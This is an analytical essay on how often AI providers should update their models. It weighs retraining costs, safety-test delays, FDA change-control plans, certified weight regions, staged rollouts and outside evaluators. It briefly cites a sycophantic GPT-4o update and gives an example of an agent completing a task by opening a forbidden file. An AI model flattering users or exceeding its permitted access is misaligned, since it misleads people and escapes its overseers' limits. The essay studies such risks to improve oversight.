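Some models go out of date so slowly that frequent retraining has almost no benefit. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten forecasting models on daily or weekly sales of tens of thousands of products, with schedules ranging from continuous retraining to none. Forecasts stayed accurate with less frequent retraining, and computing costs fell. This result is compatible with Dasari's because shopping habits are steadier than fraudsters' behaviour. Neither study covered language models, but together they suggest that a provider should measure how fast its own model goes out of date before choosing a schedule.

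The amount of change in the world can be a poor guide to how often to update a model. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) gives the example of a model that estimates house prices. If prices have changed for studio apartments but people ask only about mansions, retraining the model will not help them much.

Each update takes more than computing power. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) lists validation, governance and disruption to users among the costs of retraining too early. A hospital that has checked how a model summarises patient notes may have to repeat the check after every update, even a small one.

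Frequent updates also leave less experience with each version. If a kind of harm has not occurred in n independent conversations, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A service with 10 million conversations a day would have 200 million in 20 days, so if the harm never occurred, its rate would be below 1.5 in 100 million. After five hours, with about 2.1 million conversations, the upper bound would be 1.4 in a million, which is 96 times higher. Both bounds assume that someone would notice the harm at once. Outside researchers also need time to find a fault, reproduce it and persuade the provider that it is real.

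Several writers therefore want a delay before release. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), an opinion article, compares AI models to new drugs. Companies would keep developing models at full speed but would have to test each one thoroughly before releasing it widely.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a stricter rule that covers a company's own use of its models. The developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor. Staff could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed period had passed, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. The rule would apply only to model families that are substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. In an emergency the auditor could release one checkpoint early, for instance a patched model needed to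 counter a harmful one.

The developer could keep training during the wait. annawang considered blocking that too, but thought doing so would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

A good argument against delaying only the public release is that a model can do harm before then. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) made this point before Marius Hobbhahn did, and added that someone could steal the weights. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against such delays unless the company also delays development and internal use. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton estimates that Anthropic's internal models were about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index between late February and late September 2026. He would let companies use only publicly released models for their internal research. That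 would make the gap visible, but it would also give companies a reason to release sooner.

### Small changes and large ones

Suppose a provider has twelve changes to make, and each has an independent 2% chance of causing a regression. If it releases them all together, the chance of at least one regression is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 21.5%. Releasing them one at a time spreads the same risk over twelve updates, so each has only a 2% chance of causing a regression, but the expected total is 0.24 regressions either way.

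When an update contains only one change, staff know where to look if it causes a regression. With twelve changes in one update, they can remove half, retest, and keep halving the set of suspected changes, which takes up to four rounds. This fails if the fault comes from two changes interacting, as may have happened with GPT-4o, because there are 66 possible pairs. A provider that adds changes one at a time would see such a fault when it added the second change of the pair.

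Undoing a small update also loses less, since restoring the previous version removes one improvement instead of twelve. This advantage shrinks when a fault takes time to discover, because the provider has by then built later versions on top of the faulty one, and restoring the old weights discards their improvements too.

Software engineers have long preferred small releases for these reasons, but their experience only partly applies to language models. Successive rounds of training are hard to undo separately because they alter the same weights, and small effects take far more test cases to detect. Providers could help settle whether small updates are also better for language models by publishing how often they withdraw small and large ones.

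### The cheapest interval

A simple formula shows how the costs combine. Suppose each update costs K dollars in training, checking and compliance. Suppose also that running an out-of-date model costs nothing on the day of an update and s dollars more each day after that. With an update every T days, the daily cost of staleness climbs from 0 to sT, so it averages sT/2. The average daily cost is

C(T) = K/T + sT/2

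To find the cheapest interval, set the derivative, −K/T² + s/2, to zero. This gives

T* = √(2K/s)

With illustrative values of K = $200,000 and s = $1,000, the cheapest interval is √400, or 20 days.

| Days between updates | Updates, per day | Staleness, per day | Total, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $40,000 | $2,500 | $42,500 |
| 10 | $20,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| 20 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
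| 40 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| 80 | $2,500 | $40,000 | $42,500 |

Because of the square root, quadrupling the cost of an update only doubles the interval, to 40 days. The total also changes slowly near its minimum. Updating twice as often as the optimum, or half as often, raises the total by 25%, so a provider can choose a reasonable schedule from rough estimates.

The formula can also be solved for K, the update cost at which a given interval is cheapest. For a five-hour cycle, K = sT²/2 is about $22 if s is $1,000. Cursor's updates surely cost more than that, but its s is probably much higher too, because its training method depends on fresh feedback. If s were $1 million, the five-hour cycle would be cheapest at about $21,700 per update.

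### What a release delay adds

Now suppose that each update waits E days for its safety tests. The model is already E days out of date when it reaches users and E + T days out of date when the next one replaces it. The average cost becomes

C(T) = K/T + sT/2 + sE

The new term does not contain T, so the best interval is still 20 days. But the delay from a 28-day test adds $28,000 a day, more than the $20,000 a day that the 20-day schedule cost in total before. The total cost is now $48,000 a day, and the provider would gain more by shortening the test than by adjusting the schedule.

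It might be worth paying a good deal to shorten the test. If extra staff could cut it to 14 days but raised the cost of each update to $300,000, the best interval would rise to about 24 days and the total cost would fall to about $38,500 a day.

This assumes that the provider can start work on one update while it is still testing another. In some of Dasari's simulations, an update took 520 steps to train and deploy, updates were due every 500 steps, and only one could be in progress. Every other update was skipped, so only about 10 of the 20 budgeted updates happened. A provider with a 28-day test and a 20-day schedule that skipped every other update in the same way would update every 40 days, at a cost of $53,000 a day. Starting each update as soon as the last one finished would cost about $49,100 a day. Parallel testing would reduce this to $48,000, so it is worth doing only if it costs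 less than about $1,100 a day.

A compulsory waiting period would work similarly. If regulators applied annawang's 10 to 90 days to public releases, the wait would cost this provider $10,000 to $90,000 a day, minus the cost of any delay its own tests already caused. The provider could still update just as often, because several checkpoints could wait at once. But Cursor could not use its present method under such a rule, because feedback would come from a version at least ten days older than the one in training.

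### Fixed and variable checking costs

Some checking costs are the same for every update, such as setting up the tests, briefing outside testers and filing records in each territory. Others grow with the size of the change, such as inspecting answers that differ from the old version's or writing tests for new abilities. If changes accumulate steadily, an update after T days costs

K = F + vT

where F is the fixed part and v is the cost of checking one day's worth of changes. Dividing by T gives F/T + v. The second part is the same on every schedule, because the provider has to check the same changes eventually, so only F affects the best interval:

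T* = √(2F/s)

A provider that treats the whole cost of an update as fixed can end up updating too rarely. Suppose an update after 20 days costs $200,000, of which $50,000 is fixed and $150,000 comes from checking 20 days of changes at $7,500 a day. If the provider treated all $200,000 as fixed, it would update every 20 days, at a total cost of $20,000 a day. The best interval is 10 days, which would cost $17,500 a day.

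Checking costs may also grow faster than the size of the change, because staff have to test combinations of changes. Adding bT² to the cost of an update shortens the best interval to √(2F/(s + 2b)). In the same example, setting b at $500 shortens the interval from 10 days to about 7.

Localisation, by contrast, lengthens the best interval between updates. If five regional variants each need their own $50,000 of fixed checks, F rises to $250,000 and the best interval grows from 10 days to about 22. Federated learning or shared test results would offset part of this increase.

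Customers also have fixed costs. *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (2025) describes a system that sends each programming task to whichever of five models does it best, so it must measure the models again when their providers update them. The paper proposes a full set of measurements once a year and a reduced set after each update. In a trial with five updated models, the reduced set used 77% to 89% fewer output tokens, with an average reduction of 83%. If a provider could cut all its fixed costs to a sixth in the same way, its best interval between updates would shrink by about 60%. This estimate is optimistic because the trial counted tokens and not the time people spend interpreting the results.

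### The price of a missed regression

An update can also do harm that the tests miss. If this happens with probability p and causes damage H, the provider should add the expected harm, pH, to K. Suppose 1% of updates contain a serious regression that costs $5 million a day and lasts four days, about as long as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o was in wide use. The expected harm is 1% of $20 million, or $200,000. This doubles K to $400,000 and lengthens the best interval from 20 days to about 28.

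Much of the disagreement between advocates of fast and slow updating is about whether p depends on the size of the update. If every update carries the same risk regardless of size, fewer updates mean fewer accidents. If the risk is proportional to the amount of change, pH behaves like the variable part of the checking cost and doesn't affect the best interval. The truth is probably in between. Echterhoff and colleagues found many lost answers even between models with nearly the same accuracy, which suggests that any new set of weights carries some risk. But their models differed from each other far more than two of Cursor's checkpoints do.

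Better tests can justify faster updating even if they make each update more expensive to check. If an extra $50,000 of testing halved the 1% risk, it would reduce expected harm by $100,000. K would then fall from $400,000 to $350,000, and the best interval would shorten from about 28 days to about 26.

### Forecasting when to retrain

The formula assumes that a model goes out of date at a steady, known rate. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) developed a method for cases where the rate varies and has to be forecast. Several of them work at Block, where they build models to detect risks such as fraud.

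In their setup, new data arrives in periods, and at the start of each one the company decides whether to retrain or keep its current model. Retraining costs c, the model makes N predictions per period, and each mistake costs e. These combine into one ratio:

α = c / (eN)

α is the cost of retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. Suppose a fraud model checks 10,000 payments a week, each mistake costs $5, and retraining costs $5,000. Then α for a one-week period is $5,000/$50,000, or 0.1. Retraining breaks even if it prevents 1,000 mistakes, for example by lowering the error rate by 2.5 percentage points for four weeks.

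The aim is to choose the schedule with the lowest total cost, measured in units of eN:

total cost = α × number of retrains + sum of the error rates in each period

The method has to predict future error rates, including those of models that do not exist yet. It starts from a record of how well earlier models did on later data, which had only 21 entries in the experiments. A simple linear regression predicts the error rate from four things: when the company trained the model, when it will use the model, the time between the two, and how much the data has recently shifted. The method puts a probability distribution around each prediction to reflect its uncertainty.

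The method compares the total cost of retraining now with the total cost of waiting. For each, it uses the 95th percentile, a pessimistic estimate that the true cost should exceed only 5% of the time, and it retrains if the estimate for retraining is lower. Regol and colleagues compared this with using the median on six datasets, and the 95th percentile gave better results on five of them.

The tests covered electricity prices, flight delays, fake restaurant and hotel reviews, video game reviews, wildlife photographs and two artificial datasets, with eight decisions in each trial. Across a range of values of α, the method had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets. An earlier cost-based method, CARA, did slightly better on flight delays. Some of the margins were tiny, such as 0.1293 against 0.1294 on the fake reviews, but on the wildlife photographs the method's cost was 3.05, against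 3.74 for the next best.

The electricity results show how the decisions change with cost. An "oracle" that knows the future in advance gives the best possible result.

| Method | Retrains, α = 0.9 | Total cost, α = 0.9 | Retrains, α = 0.1 | Total cost, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regol and colleagues | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| CARA | 0.0 | 2.78 | 0.33 | 2.73 |
| Retrain when the data shifts (ADWIN, 5% setting) | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
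| Oracle | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

When retraining was expensive, the new method came very close to the best possible result. When retraining was cheap, the method retrained less than half as often as the oracle and was about eight percentage points less accurate. Regol and colleagues also tested the method with wrong values of α on one dataset, and only large errors raised its cost by more than 1%.

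A fixed schedule may do nearly as well. In Dasari's simulations, fixed schedules usually beat rules that retrain when errors rise or the data shifts. After an abrupt change, accuracy was 70.3% with a fixed schedule and about 61% to 62% with the two reactive rules. The error-based rule often used up its budget reacting to random noise before the real change came. Reactive rules did slightly better only when conditions kept switching back and forth, and that difference could have been due to chance.

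Dasari also found that the schedule hardly mattered if the model learned a little from every new example. This is encouraging for continual learning, but he used simple linear models that received the right answer immediately after each prediction, and chatbots seldom get such feedback on their advice.

### Harms that are hard to price

Regol and colleagues give every mistake the same weight, which may be reasonable for flight delays but does not work well for safety. Suppose an update raises a chatbot's rate of severe harm from 1 to 2 in 10 million conversations. A service with 10 million conversations a day would then have one more severe incident a day on average. But the chatbot's overall error rate would barely change, so a forecast of average performance would not show the increase. A direct test would need about 235 million cases per version to detect it reliably.

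Many of these costs fall on people other than the provider, and some of the provider's own costs are no loss to society. Suppose that $750 of the $1,000 in s comes from customers moving to a rival. The rival gains that $750, so society's s is only about $250. If the $200,000 of expected harm falls on the public, society's K is $400,000, while the provider's is $200,000. The best interval is then 20 days for the provider and about 57 days for society. Competition can widen this gap, because faster updates by rivals raise the provider's s but not society's.

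People can also disagree about the size of the harm. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026), which proposes another cost-based rule, acknowledges that such rules are less useful when the effects of a bad model are diffuse or contested. The square root makes the schedule somewhat less sensitive to this disagreement. If one estimate of H is $2 million and another is $200 million, a 1% risk adds between $20,000 and $2 million to K. The best interval then ranges from 21 to 66 days, about a threefold difference from a hundredfold difference in H.

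A provider can set a limit on such harms instead of pricing them. It might release a version only after a fixed set of safety tests shows that the risk is below a stated level, and choose the cheapest schedule that leaves time for those tests. If the tests take 28 days and the provider cannot test two versions at once, it would update every 28 days, even though the formula gives 20.

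## Ways to make each update cheaper to check

When safety tests take 28 days, a provider that wants to update more often has to shorten the tests or run the full set on fewer updates. Most proposals do one of these. Others move part of the checking to the businesses that use the model or to the days just after release.

### Matching the review to the change

In *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, The Future Society proposes matching the depth of a review to the type of update. An update that expands capabilities, adds a feature or brings the model to a new platform would get a comprehensive risk assessment. A minor performance gain or a new developer tool would get a simplified assessment or none. The rules would also encourage safety improvements, but these still need checking, since Shire and Kim found that safety training can disturb a monitor.

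Fully assessing only the updates that could raise systemic risk might save less time than one would expect. The Future Society judged that 61.1% of the updates it studied could do so. If each of those needs 20 working days and each of the rest needs one, 100 updates take about 1,260 days instead of 2,000, or 37% less. Some of the 61.1% would need only part of an assessment, though. For a new iPhone app, a provider could study the new users and skip the chemistry tests.

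A bigger problem is that staff must choose the level of review before they know what the update does. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update of April 2025 to be fairly subtle, so it might well have received the simplified assessment. The Future Society acknowledges that it is hard to define and measure changes well enough to keep a large capability gain from being classed as a small one. It recommends clear thresholds, standard public documentation for every change, and monitoring of how updates affect behaviour over time.

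A provider could instead run a day of automated tests on every update and use the results to decide which ones need a full assessment. Suppose that 10 of 100 updates contain a serious change, and that the tests catch 80% of those and wrongly flag 10% of the other 90. The provider then carries out 17 full assessments, and the total falls to 440 days of work, but two serious changes are missed. Sending an update for full assessment if either its description or its test results look worrying would catch more of them, but would lose much of the time saved. The tests should compare each update with the last fully assessed version, as in the Code of Practice's "similarly safe" rule.

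### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a similar problem in medical devices. It evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A manufacturer that wants to change the device later generally has to apply again. This is awkward for software that its maker keeps retraining, so in 2019 the FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes in its original application and the FDA approves them along with the device.

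The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance that the changed device should have.
- The modification protocol specifies the data, retraining method, tests and pass marks.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will keep the device safe.

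The manufacturer can then make a listed change without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol and documents the result. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a later version of the guidance, keeps the same three parts.

If the retrained device misses its pass mark, the plan no longer covers the change. A significant change will then probably need a new application, and if the manufacturer releases the change without one, the FDA can seize the device or seek a court order. Altering the plan generally requires a new application too. The FDA advises manufacturers to list only a limited number of specific changes that they can test, so a plan can't cover changes they think of later.

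The rules also offer some protection against gradual decline. Many devices reach the American market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that the FDA authorised before any changes were made under the plan. A changed version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

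One manufacturer has used a plan to update Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) and specificity (the share of people without the disease that it correctly clears). The developers made sure no patient's data appeared in both the training and test sets. They also checked no subgroup of patients did meaningfully worse than under the previous version.

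The overall targets provide a fixed baseline, but the subgroup check's baseline moves if it compares each version only with the previous one. If the check allows a loss of 5 percentage points, for example, four updates could each lower one group's performance by 4 points and still pass, for a total drop of 16 points.

Few manufacturers use these plans. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4% (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). Of those plans, 72% reported a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way to notify users. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure for 2024 alone, with plans for 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. The studies covered different sets of devices,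 which may explain some of the gap.

Dabek and colleagues concluded that unidentified barriers were discouraging manufacturers. One barrier may be that a company has to design and defend the tests for a change long before it knows whether it will want to make that change.

Such a plan is harder to write for a general-purpose model. The FDA is open to considering changes based on generative AI, according to *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. But *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that an approved plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

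Fibresolve does one job, and two numbers describe most of its performance. If OpenAI planned to make ChatGPT better at spreadsheets, it could easily set a pass mark for spreadsheets. But it would also need pass marks for everything else the training might affect, including refusals, honesty and medical advice, and nobody has a complete list of those things.

A provider could still write a useful plan for narrower changes. The plan might specify how to reset a monitor's threshold to keep false alarms at 1%, or how many answers may change when the provider stores the weights less precisely. It would not cover a new base model or Cursor's training on live user feedback. Products built for one purpose, such as hiring tools, are better candidates for these plans because their owners can define good performance.

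The AI Act makes an exception for changes determined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how much detail the provider must give about them. European companies may therefore have to decide this for themselves. The paper treats the American plans as the most developed example to learn from.

### A region of weights with a guarantee

A provider would not need to describe a change in advance if it could prove that no change within certain limits would break a rule. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, try to find such limits. They look for a region T around the model's current weights that satisfies this condition:

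for every w′ in T, the average of φ(w′, x, y) ≤ δ

w′ is a possible new set of weights, x is an input, y is the correct answer, φ is a score where lower is better, and δ is the highest acceptable average score. If φ counts wrong answers and δ is 0.1, every model in the region gets at least 90% of the answers right.

Searching regions of every shape is impractical, so the researchers mostly use a box, in which each weight has a lowest and a highest permitted value. To check a box, they work out the range of outputs each layer could produce. Suppose the score for the correct answer is one weight multiplied by an input of 3. If the weight can range from 1.8 to 2.2, the score lies between 5.4 and 6.6. If the score for the wrong answer can't exceed 5.2, the model answers correctly with any weights in the box.

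If the weight can instead range from 1.5 to 2.5, the score could fall to 4.5, and the guarantee fails. In a real network, the two scores depend partly on the same weights, so their worst cases may never occur together. The method has to assume they could, which makes the certified box smaller than the safe region.

The algorithm looks for a large box by trading its size against the rule. It uses the formula

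size of T + λ × (δ − certified error)

where λ is a penalty that the algorithm raises while the certified error is above the limit. It then checks the finished box separately. After that, developers can train the model on any data with any method. If a training step pushes a weight outside its range, the software moves it back to the nearest permitted value. To protect two properties at once, developers keep the weights within the overlap of two boxes.

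Nobody has to repeat the certified test after an update, because the result already covers every model in the box. The extra computing time was modest on a small problem. Training a model in two stages to recognise handwritten digits took about 43 seconds, including 13 seconds to find the box, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

The networks were tiny compared with a chatbot's. The digit model had two small convolutional layers, which detect patterns in an image, and one output layer. For ResNet18, a larger image model, the researchers certified only the final classifier. In the text tests, they left the language models unchanged and certified a single added layer, which used the models' numerical summaries of text to recognise hate speech or classify text as positive, neutral or negative. The guaranteed minimum accuracy on the original task was high enough to be useful. Accuracy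 on the new data either matched or was slightly below that of a standard method without guarantees.

A guarantee can also leave a model little room to learn. In one digit test, a model confined to its box reached only 20% accuracy on the second task. Accuracy rose to about 73% when the researchers used examples of the second task to choose the box and froze 82.5% of the weights. So a provider may need to know roughly what its next update is for to find a useful box.

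Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that the calculated ranges get looser as networks get deeper and wider. In a deep network, the early layers may have almost no room to change. They argue that the method could in principle work for models of any size, but their experiments did not certify the internal weights of a language model.

The method also needs a score for each example and a fair sample of the cases that matter. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the researchers' formula for a bounded score adds about 3.9 percentage points to the measured error rate to allow for chance. That margin may be acceptable for sorting reviews, but it is too large for a harm that occurs once in a million conversations.

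Many safety properties don't have such a score. Developers can label whether a text is hate speech, but they have no formula for whether an agent is deceiving its user over a week-long task. They also can't take a fair sample of future attacks, because attackers will change their methods. A certified refusal rate of 99% is also an average, so the model could still answer the most dangerous 1% of requests.

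For now, the method looks more promising for monitors than for the models they check. A content filter with a small classifier on top of a frozen model closely resembles the setup in the hate-speech test. If a provider retrains that classifier every week, a certified box could guarantee that each new version still catches most of the known examples. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also suggest using such guarantees to support changes under the FDA's plans.

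### Checks by businesses that use a model

A business that builds on another company's model can test less often by pinning a snapshot. If the provider releases a snapshot every month and keeps each one available for a year, the business can test once a year instead of twelve times. But it then receives a year of changes at once, and until it switches, it misses any safety fixes to the weights.

Pinning lasts only until the provider retires the snapshot, sometimes with little or no notice. A business that has four weeks' notice and needs six weeks for its tests must either switch before finishing them or suspend its product. It should save the old version's answers to its test questions before retirement, since it can't run that version afterward.

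Pinning also does not protect a business from faults in the software that runs the model. *Test Before You Deploy* cites Anthropic's August 2025 report on three faults that affected Claude Sonnet 4 without any change to the API. Among them, routing errors affected up to 16% of requests, and another fault put stray characters into answers.

The paper proposes that businesses check updates themselves in three steps. First, they write a production contract, which sets measurable requirements for the model's behaviour. Next, they group their tests by risk, so that a good average can't hide a serious failure in one area. Finally, a compatibility gate compares the results with the contract and holds back any update that falls short. Staff can then change the prompt, revise the workflow or switch to a fallback, and rerun the tests.

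For a coding assistant, the contract might require more than 95% of its database programs to pass their tests, all of its structured data to have a valid format, and none of its code to contain a known security fault. OpenAI or Anthropic couldn't set these requirements for every customer, because an extra sentence in a model's output can be harmless in a chat window but break another company's software.

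The researchers tested the idea on seven Claude models with 25 prompts about authentication, data validation and structured output. They ran each prompt three to five times by hand, for a total of 525 to 875 responses if every model got every prompt. Database and authentication code stayed stable, but structured output changed more. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when asked for Python, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra information. Tests of code quality alone might have missed these changes, which could easily break a product.

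*Test Before You Deploy* rightly calls its trial exploratory. The researchers wrote the prompts around failures they expected and set the pass marks by intuition. They used Claude's website, which does not show the exact version of a model, so they could not be sure what had changed. Some comparisons were between small and large models, which is more like switching products than receiving an update. A few runs can also easily miss occasional faults, since a prompt that fails 10% of the time will still pass five runs in a row 59% of the time.

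A contract that allows no failures can block an update that made nothing worse. Suppose a model writes insecure code 1% of the time, both before and after an update. If the business runs 200 security tests, there is about an 87% chance that at least one will fail and block the update. The business could compare the old and new failure rates instead, but it would need many more tests to detect a small change.

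Customers also repeat each other's checks. If 1,000 businesses each spend two days testing the same update, that takes 2,000 working days in total. A provider could save some of this work by publishing its own results for each kind of task. A business can use tests to block an update only if it can stay on the old version. If the provider changes the model without notice, the tests can only detect problems afterwards.

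### Small rollouts and quick reversals

Automated regression tests take the least staff time to repeat. The provider runs each updated model on a stored set of requests and blocks the release if too many results get worse. The tests miss any behaviour that nobody thought to include.

Tests of agents should cover the steps as well as the outcome, because a test of the outcome alone would pass an agent that finished its task by opening a forbidden file. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, recommend measuring how often an agent breaks its constraints and how complete its record of actions is, along with whether it succeeds.

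In a staged release, the provider first gives the update to a small share of users. If a service handles 10 million conversations a day, a 1% rollout covers 100,000 of them. The table shows how long such a rollout must run to have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure, assuming failures are independent.

| How often the failure occurs | Expected failures per day in the rollout | Time for a 95% chance of at least one |
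|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 conversations | 100 | About 43 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 30 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 300 days |

A few days are therefore enough to find crashes, broken formats and other common faults. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would happen about once a day after full release, but the provider would probably not see it in a month-long rollout. These times also assume that someone recognises every failure, and if monitors and user reports catch only half of them, detection takes twice as long.

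Some common failures can also go unnoticed. The sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, did well in a trial with a small number of users. A random 1% of users may include few skilled attackers. Harms that develop over weeks, such as emotional dependence, will not appear in a three-day rollout, however many users receive the update.

Rolling back to the previous version limits how long a known fault lasts. The provider needs to keep the old checkpoint and enough servers to run it, and should decide beforehand what evidence will trigger a rollback. Suppose a fault affects one conversation in 1,000, and finding it and rolling back take two days. The fault would affect about 20,000 conversations after a full release, but only about 200 in a 1% rollout.

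Rolling back an update can't recover leaked data or undo an agent's purchases, and it brings back any weakness the update fixed. The provider must also restore the monitor settings that match the old version. For some faults, temporarily changing a filter or system prompt is quicker, as OpenAI found with the sycophantic update.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators spend much of their short testing period arranging access, learning the company's software and, as METR found in 2025, waiting for answers. Evaluators with standing access could settle most of this before a new version is ready and design tests while it is still being trained. If they finished 21 days of a 28-day assessment before release, and the results still applied to the final version, a model updated monthly would have an up-to-date result 77% of the time instead of 7%.

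*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal auditors, who work for a company but report to its board, so they have some independence from the teams they check. They can be employees, outside specialists or a mixture of both. The paper compares audits of a model's behaviour, of the systems around it (such as monitoring and access controls) and of the company's decision-making.

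Audits of the model give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they cost the most, delay releases the most and go out of date fastest. A provider's decision-making changes more slowly than its models, so an audit of it stays useful for longer. If a provider updates its model every week, evaluators could therefore review its release procedure once or twice a year and inspect a random sample of the updates.

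Suppose the provider makes 52 updates in a year and skips a required test on five of them. An evaluator who inspects ten updates at random has about a 67% chance of picking at least one of those five. Staff might also skip fewer tests if they know an update could be inspected. But a serious fault might be in one of the 42 updates that nobody inspected.

Evaluators who see more technical information can reach better-founded conclusions, but giving them that information increases the security risk. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving people different levels of access, letting them examine sensitive material only in a controlled environment, and limiting how long or how much they can use it. Employees pose less of a security risk than an outside firm, but people may reasonably doubt their independence.

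Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for its rivals. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had pledged to match this commitment.

The promises alone are not evidence that either company now checks its updates faster or better. Safety reports on later models would be better evidence if they named the evaluators, gave the dates of their access and included conclusions that, unlike those in METR's 2025 report, did not need the company's approval. Even evaluators with good access may not be able to determine what an update has changed, as the disagreement among outside testers of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests.

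### What each method saves and misses

| Method | Cost it reduces | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered review | Full assessments of minor updates | A harmful change that staff judged to be minor |
| Changes approved in advance | Repeated applications to a regulator | Side effects that the plan does not test for |
| Certified regions of weights | Repeating a certified test after each update | Harms without a formal score; loose limits in large networks |
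| Version pinning | Customers' tests of every update | Late safety fixes and a forced switch at retirement |
| Deployers' gates | Repairs to products that an update would break | Rare faults, and silent updates that customers can't refuse |
| Automated regression tests | Staff time for each update | Behaviours that nobody thought to test |
| Staged release | Harm from common faults | Rare, slow or unrecognised harms |
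| Rollback | Time that a known fault stays in use | Harm already done, and the return of older faults |
| Embedded evaluators | Delays in getting access and information | Dependence on the company, and updates that nobody inspects |
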